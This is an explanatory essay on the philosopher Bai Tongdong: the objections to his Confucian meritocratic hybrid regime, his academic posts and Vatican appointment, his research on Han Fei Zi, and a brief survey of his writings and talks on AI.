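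Bai has answered this kind of complaint by saying that he is comparing ideals. He argues that the faults are inherent in one person, one vote, and that the real cases he cites only illustrate them. This doesn't seem to meet the objection, because his claim that most voters will remain ill-informed and self-interested is about real people, and it should apply to examiners and senators too.

In the *Journal of Confucian Philosophy and Culture*, Steven Wall, a philosopher who largely sympathises with Bai, distinguishes "meritocratic instrumentalism", which justifies giving power to able people by the results, from "natural aristocracy", which holds that it is fitting in itself for the best to rule. He questions whether someone who looks only at results can tell a true pilot from a lucky one. Bai replies that the public can judge only by results, so the best it can do is examine a long record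 of decisions and look for traits that reliably go with governing well. He also fears that talk of natural superiority would lead back to metaphysics and perhaps to oppression.

That is sensible, but it creates a problem for the hybrid regime. Bai holds that the people are the ones who can say whether government has served them. If results are the test of merit, the people's judgment should count heavily in deciding who stays in the upper house, which would then look more like an elected chamber.

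### Do unequal powers insult citizens?

Patten expects many readers to find Bai's view of ordinary voters "self-satisfied and contemptuous". Bai judges governments by how well they serve people's interests, but the underlying philosophical objection is that people may also have an interest in how decisions are made and in having an equal part in making them. It is also not obvious which results count as good. Bai mentions economic growth several times, but politics is supposed to decide how much growth matters compared with other goals.

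Wall distinguishes basic moral equality, which means that everyone has the same moral standing, from social equality, which means that people relate to one another as equals. In politics, social equality requires that they rule together. Wall thinks Bai's proposal conflicts only with social equality, and Bai agrees. Bai adds that people who rank low in politics may excel in other parts of life, so a society with many scales of achievement need not make anyone feel inferior overall.

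But Bai also says that the prestige of the upper house would teach the masses that taking part in politics is a right they have to earn. An egalitarian will find that lesson insulting. Bai admits that he can't persuade anyone who regards self-government through equal votes as a fundamental value, and further argument probably can't resolve that disagreement.

Yarran Hominh criticizes Bai from the left. In *In Defense of Political Equality* (2022), he argues that Bai's parallel between ancient China and early modern Europe leaves out capitalism. In Bai's account of the criticism, capitalism trains people to put themselves first, so it is partly responsible for the selfishness Bai finds in voters, and a meritocracy in the same economy would decay into an oligarchy. Hominh compares Bai with Gandhi, who wanted to reform the Indian *varna* system to base it on worth instead of birth. B. R. Ambedkar,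 who opposed caste, answered that without economic and social change the reformed system would become a caste system again.

Bai replies that China's hereditary order, unlike India's, did collapse. He shares some of the worry about money in politics and wants the state to do more than leave things to the market, but he distrusts revolutions and thinks those against rigged systems have produced worse ones. He answers "until then!" to the demand that society lift everyone up to full participation, meaning that people with greater abilities should have a bigger voice until everybody has reached the same level. But those people would also have a large say in deciding when that had happened.

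### Would the plan serve authoritarian rule?

Sungmoon Kim, writing in the same symposium as Patten, calls Bai's proposal "liberal nondemocracy". Patten doubts that such a regime could last, because citizens with free speech and the right to assemble would use those rights to demand democracy, and the government would have to give way or take the rights back.

Bai argues that Confucians can accept rights on their own grounds in three ways. They can restate a right as someone else's duty, keep rights as a fallback for when good relations break down, or value rights for the sake of some higher Confucian good. But Patten asks what the rulers would do when people used free speech against them.

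Bai put his case more sharply in 2026 in *Democracy and liberalism are incompatible*, where he defines democracy as majority rule and liberalism as the rule of law and the protection of individual liberties. Populist parties such as Germany's AfD rise by winning votes, so he sees their success as a product of democracy and a danger to liberalism. He concludes that anyone who loves liberalism should want to limit democracy.

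The Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit agrees that elections alone can do great damage but rejects the definition. In *Democracy without liberalism is not democracy*, he argues that the point of democracy is to give people power to check their government, which requires free media, independent courts and freedom from persecution as well as votes. This is partly a dispute about words, since Bai wants to keep all of those protections. But Pettit's account also suggests why they might not survive on their own. They let ordinary people challenge those in power, and Bai doubts that most people can judge policy well enough to do so.

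Bai says that he is not defending any "China model" and is deeply suspicious of the hype about one. When MO* Magazine asked him about Marxism, he answered that his work "has nothing to do with" it. His proposals support his claim that he is not defending a China model, because free elections to a lower house and enforceable rights would be a large change in a one-party state. The 2012 book supports it less, because it claims that China has never had an authoritarian regime. A government could still use his criticism of voters and ignore the rest. In a footnote to the 2008 article, Bai raised the case of Iran, which also combines elections with a selected elite. He wrote that a Confucian would have to show that the Iranian clergy's religious expertise is irrelevant to governing, and that a Confucian regime would not go the same way.

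## What are his posts and research now, and what has he written about AI?

Bai's main post since 2010 has been as a professor in Fudan University's School of Philosophy, and he published both of his English-language books while there. Fudan also lists him as a doctoral supervisor. His courses there extend well beyond Confucianism to Plato's *Republic*, early analytic philosophy and Han Fei Zi. His class on readings in Western moral philosophy won him a Fudan teaching award in 2019 and a Shanghai one in 2023.

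Since 2011 Bai has also directed a Fudan programme that teaches Chinese philosophy in English to master's and visiting students. By Bai's count it has enrolled more than 100 students from nearly 40 countries, most of them from North America and Europe, or about eight students a year if the count runs to 2024. It won a first prize for teaching from Shanghai in 2017, for an entry whose title mentioned "cultural soft power". The Berggruen Institute counts the programme among activities meant "to introduce new political norms" drawn from traditional Chinese philosophy.

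Bai also credits the programme with helping Fudan in the QS university rankings, which have placed its philosophy department first in Asia and, a few times, among the top 50 in the world. QS relies heavily on surveys of academics, so it is hard to tell how much difference one programme makes.

### Other posts and an outdated title

Bai also holds two New York University teaching posts, both based in Shanghai. Since 2014 he has been a Global Professor of Law in the law school's study programme there, where he teaches traditional Chinese political and legal philosophy. In 2020 he became an adjunct professor of philosophy at NYU Shanghai, the university's campus in the city. Boston University describes him as a professor at Fudan, the law school and NYU Shanghai, without distinguishing between the three posts.

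NYU Shanghai, the Berggruen Institute, Georgetown University and Fudan itself still call Bai the Dongfang Chair Professor at Fudan, but he probably no longer holds that title. *Dongfang* means "eastern", and the chair comes from a Shanghai scheme for specially appointed professors, which some translators call "Eastern Scholar" or "Oriental Scholar". Bai's list of posts shows the chair ending in 2020, and his list of awards gives two terms, 2011–2014 and 2017–2020. Fudan's page dates the chair from 2011 to the present, but it includes no post or fellowship that began after 2017, so it probably hasn't been updated since his second term.

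Bai spent much of 2016 to 2018 away from Fudan. In January and February 2016 he taught Confucian political philosophy at the Free University Berlin. He spent 2016–2017 at Harvard's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics as a Fulbright scholar and a fellow of the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank. He spent 2017–2018 at Peking University on a second Berggruen fellowship. He was finishing *Against Political Equality* around this time, and he tried out parts of its argument at two workshops at the Harvard centre in 2017, on a Confucian world order in February and on Confucian rights in May.

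From 2021 to 2023 Bai was a senior fellow of the George H. W. Bush Foundation for U.S.-China Relations. He also lists ten years, up to 2023, as an adjunct research professor at the Unirule Institute of Economics, a free-market think tank in Beijing that the authorities forced to close in 2019. His connection to Unirule suggests that he doesn't speak for the government, although an adjunct title is a fairly weak tie.

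### The Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences

On June 5, 2023, the Vatican announced that Pope Francis had appointed Bai to the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences. He was the first Chinese academic to join, according to AsiaNews' *Chinese political philosopher joins the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences*. John Paul II set up the academy in 1994 to advise the Holy See, the Catholic Church's central government, on economics, sociology, law and political science. The Church can use the academy's work to develop Catholic social doctrine on matters such as labour, poverty and the duties of the state.

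Members serve for ten years and need not be Catholic, according to the statutes quoted in *The Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences* (2023), a post on the Catholic news blog Clerical Whispers. When Bai joined, the 35 members included the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jeffrey Sachs and Mario Draghi, who is also a former prime minister of Italy. The pope appointed two other scholars at the same time. Tracey Rowland is an Australian theologian who specialises in the thought of Pope Benedict XVI, and Justin Farrell is a Yale sociologist who studies class, moral conflict and the environment, according to The Boston Pilot's *Pope names Australian, American, Chinese scholars to papal academy*.

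AsiaNews connects Bai's appointment with the pope's interest in China and with a wider debate about freedom, autocracy and the common good. This is the agency's interpretation, though a plausible one, since the academy was about to hold a workshop in Rome on understanding China "from its own perspective". The statutes require only competence in the social sciences and moral integrity, so membership does not mean that the Church shares Bai's view of political equality. In the first Vatican talk that Bai lists, given at a session on disability in April 2024, he compared Plato and Confucius on physical and moral disabilities and on what makes a life worth living.

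### Han Fei Zi's case against the virtuous ruler

For several years Bai's main research has been on the thinker Han Fei Zi, who would have rejected much of what Bai proposes. Han Fei Zi, whom NYU Shanghai describes as "a real-life princeling", belonged to the ruling family of Han, one of the weakest of the large states of his time. He died in a Qin prison three years before Qin conquered Han.

Bai has been interested in Han Fei Zi since at least 2010. In a 2011 article, he asked whether Han Fei Zi was the first modern political philosopher, which fits his claim of an early Chinese modernity. China's National Social Sciences Fund supported his project on Han Fei Zi's political philosophy from 2017 to 2020, and since then he has published about ten articles and chapters on the subject. He has been a vice president of the Association for Legalism Studies since 2018 and a director of the Chinese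 Confucian Academy since 2020.

In March 2019, some months before Princeton published his defence of meritocracy, Bai gave a talk at Harvard's centre in Shanghai titled "Against Virtue Politics – Han Fei Zi's Critique of Confucian Meritocracy". He gave it again in Wuhan in July 2024. In 2020 he published a reconstruction of Han Fei Zi's criticisms of Confucianism in Chinese.

The criticisms are in the *Han Feizi*, the collection of essays under Han Fei Zi's name. Han Fei Zi points out that great sages and great tyrants each appear perhaps once in a thousand generations, and that nearly all rulers fall somewhere in between. A state that depends on a sage will therefore be badly governed almost all the time. He compares such a state to a starving man who goes a hundred days without food while waiting for fine grain and meat. With clear laws and a secure throne, he argues, a mediocre ruler can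 keep order.

Han Fei Zi also doubts that virtue has much effect on the public. He writes that Confucius was one of the greatest sages but only seventy men followed him, while Duke Ai of Lu, an inferior ruler, commanded everyone in the state, including Confucius. Kindness may have worked in antiquity, when people were few and goods were plentiful. But if a man has five sons and each of them has five more, he has twenty-five grandsons before he dies, and people begin to fight over scarce goods. Another of Bai's 2020 articles is on Han Fei Zi's account of this transition from antiquity to "modernity".

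The argument about pretence causes the most trouble for Bai's own proposal. If a ruler reveals which qualities he admires, ambitious people will pretend to have them. King Kuai of Yan admired men of worth, so his minister Zizhi pretended not to want the throne. The king handed him the state and died in the turmoil that followed. Han Fei Zi's remedy is to ignore character and compare what officials promised with what they did. In one of his stories, the keeper of the hat sees the Marquis of Han asleep and covers him with a robe. When the marquis wakes up, he punishes the keeper of the robe for neglecting his job and the keeper of the hat for exceeding his.

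This is close to Patten's objection that people who want a seat in Bai's upper house would learn to please whoever selects them. The hybrid regime has some protection because its elections and legal rights do not depend on anyone's virtue. But its selectors would still have to recognise good character, which is much easier to fake than a good examination result. Bai's advice that the public should look at a long record of decisions is closer to Han Fei Zi's method than to a Confucian's trust in moral example.

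Bai has also written about the view of human nature behind these arguments. Han Fei Zi is traditionally considered a student of Xunzi, a Confucian who taught that human nature is bad. In a 2022 article, Bai asks whether Han Fei Zi really inherited this idea. In another article from that year, Bai discusses why Han Fei Zi, who called punishment and reward the ruler's "two handles", relied more on punishment.

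The two men are furthest apart on relations between states. In a 2024 article and several talks, Bai discusses what he calls Han Fei Zi's realist theory of international relations. Realists think a state must rely on its own power because nobody else will protect it. One of the talks, in March 2023, was titled "Diplomacy is useless and even harmful!", which was roughly Han Fei Zi's view. Advisers kept urging weak states like his to join alliances for or against Qin. He replied that the state lost land or soldiers either way while the advisers grew rich, and that a ruler would do better to put his own laws and army in order.

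Mencius had faced the same problem in Teng, a tiny state between two large ones. He told its ruler to deepen the moats, raise the walls and hold out with his people, if they were willing to die rather than desert him. Bai compared Mencius and Han Fei Zi with Plato in a 2021 article on how to defend a small state. Han Fei Zi's position seriously challenges Bai's New Tian Xia order.

In 2023 Bai published what he called a Legalist critique of Pettit's book *The State*, three years before the two disagreed in print about democracy and liberalism. This does not mean he has become a Legalist, as he also continued to present the Confucian side. In October 2024 he gave a talk in Hainan on whether meritocracy is Chinese or universal.

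### The project for 2024–2028

Bai is now the principal investigator of a larger project from the same state fund, titled in English "Investigations of the Contemporary Reconstruction of the Conceptual Systems of Traditional Chinese Political Philosophy", which runs from 2024 to 2028. Traditional political terms are difficult to use today because they do not match modern ones. *Tianxia*, for instance, can mean the whole world or just the territory a Chinese emperor ruled, so a scholar building a theory on it has to choose between these meanings.

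Since 2016 Xi Jinping has called on Chinese scholars to develop their own concepts instead of borrowing them from the West, and the project's title fits that policy. But it also describes what Bai had been doing with Mencius since before he moved to Fudan. In 2024 he published an article on how to construct a "thin" political philosophy and another on the *Guanzi*, an ancient collection that mixes Daoist and Legalist ideas.

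Some of Bai's recent work is more practical. In 2023 he gave talks in Hong Kong and Beijing, and one online for the University of Oslo, on a Confucian-inspired proposal for dealing with the strength of the state, the refugee crisis and climate change together. He spoke on the same subject in Zurich and at Peking University in 2024.

### Technology and AI

Technology is a small part of Bai's work. Two of the 265 entries in his list of lectures, which runs to November 2024, are about AI. He has also published two six-page articles in Chinese, one on technology in general and one on AI.

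The earlier article is "The Middle Way in the Face of Technological Challenges" (面对技术挑战的中庸之道), from the second issue of the *Peking University Journal* in 2017. The "middle way", or *zhongyong*, is the Confucian ideal of avoiding both excess and deficiency. It is not always the midpoint between two positions. In the *Analects*, when two students ask whether they should act at once on what they learn, Confucius tells the rash one to wait and the timid one to go ahead. Bai had already applied the idea to universities in a 2015 talk, looking for a middle way between mass and elite education and between critical thinking and rote learning. It isn't clear from the article's title which extremes he had in mind for technology.

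Two years later Bai turned to AI itself. In April 2019 he gave a talk titled "A Confucian Perspective on the Implications of AI Developments" at a seminar on AI and the human person at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in California. Later that year he published "Rethinking the Development of Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Chinese Philosophy" in the ninth issue of the *Academic Journal of Zhongzhou*. He gave the Santa Clara talk again in December 2020, at an event on AI and intercultural robotics that involved Tongji University in Shanghai and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany.

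Bai wrote both articles and gave both talks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, at a time when few people had used a system of that kind. Their titles show a Confucian or Chinese approach but not his conclusions. Those are hard to infer from his politics, because someone who wants able people to have more power in government may or may not want to give any of it to able machines.

In 2023 Bai reviewed *Sex Robots*, a collection edited by Ruiping Fan and Mark Cherry, for the journal *Dao*. The book is about the social impact of sex robots and the future of human relations.

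Bai returned to AI in April 2026 at a symposium in Rome, at the headquarters of the Jesuit journal *La Civiltà Cattolica*. The programme in China Forum for Civilizational Dialogue's *The Human Impact of the AI Revolution* (2026) lists him on the panel on Catholic social thought, with speakers from the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Pontifical Gregorian University and Georgetown. Their two questions were whether the Church's teaching on human dignity helps with the challenges of AI, and whether AI can contribute to "integral human development", the Church's term for the development of the whole person and not only of the economy. Bai also took part in the closing conversation.

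Speakers throughout the meeting contrasted a rationalist and individualist Western idea of the person with a more holistic one in Confucianism and Buddhism, according to the Berkley Center's *Georgetown Symposium Explores Chinese and Western Perspectives on AI*. Bai's panel discussed a parallel between Catholic teaching, which treats people's dependence on one another as a source of strength and dignity, and many Eastern traditions, which also emphasise interdependence. The Berkley Center does not attribute these themes to Bai personally.
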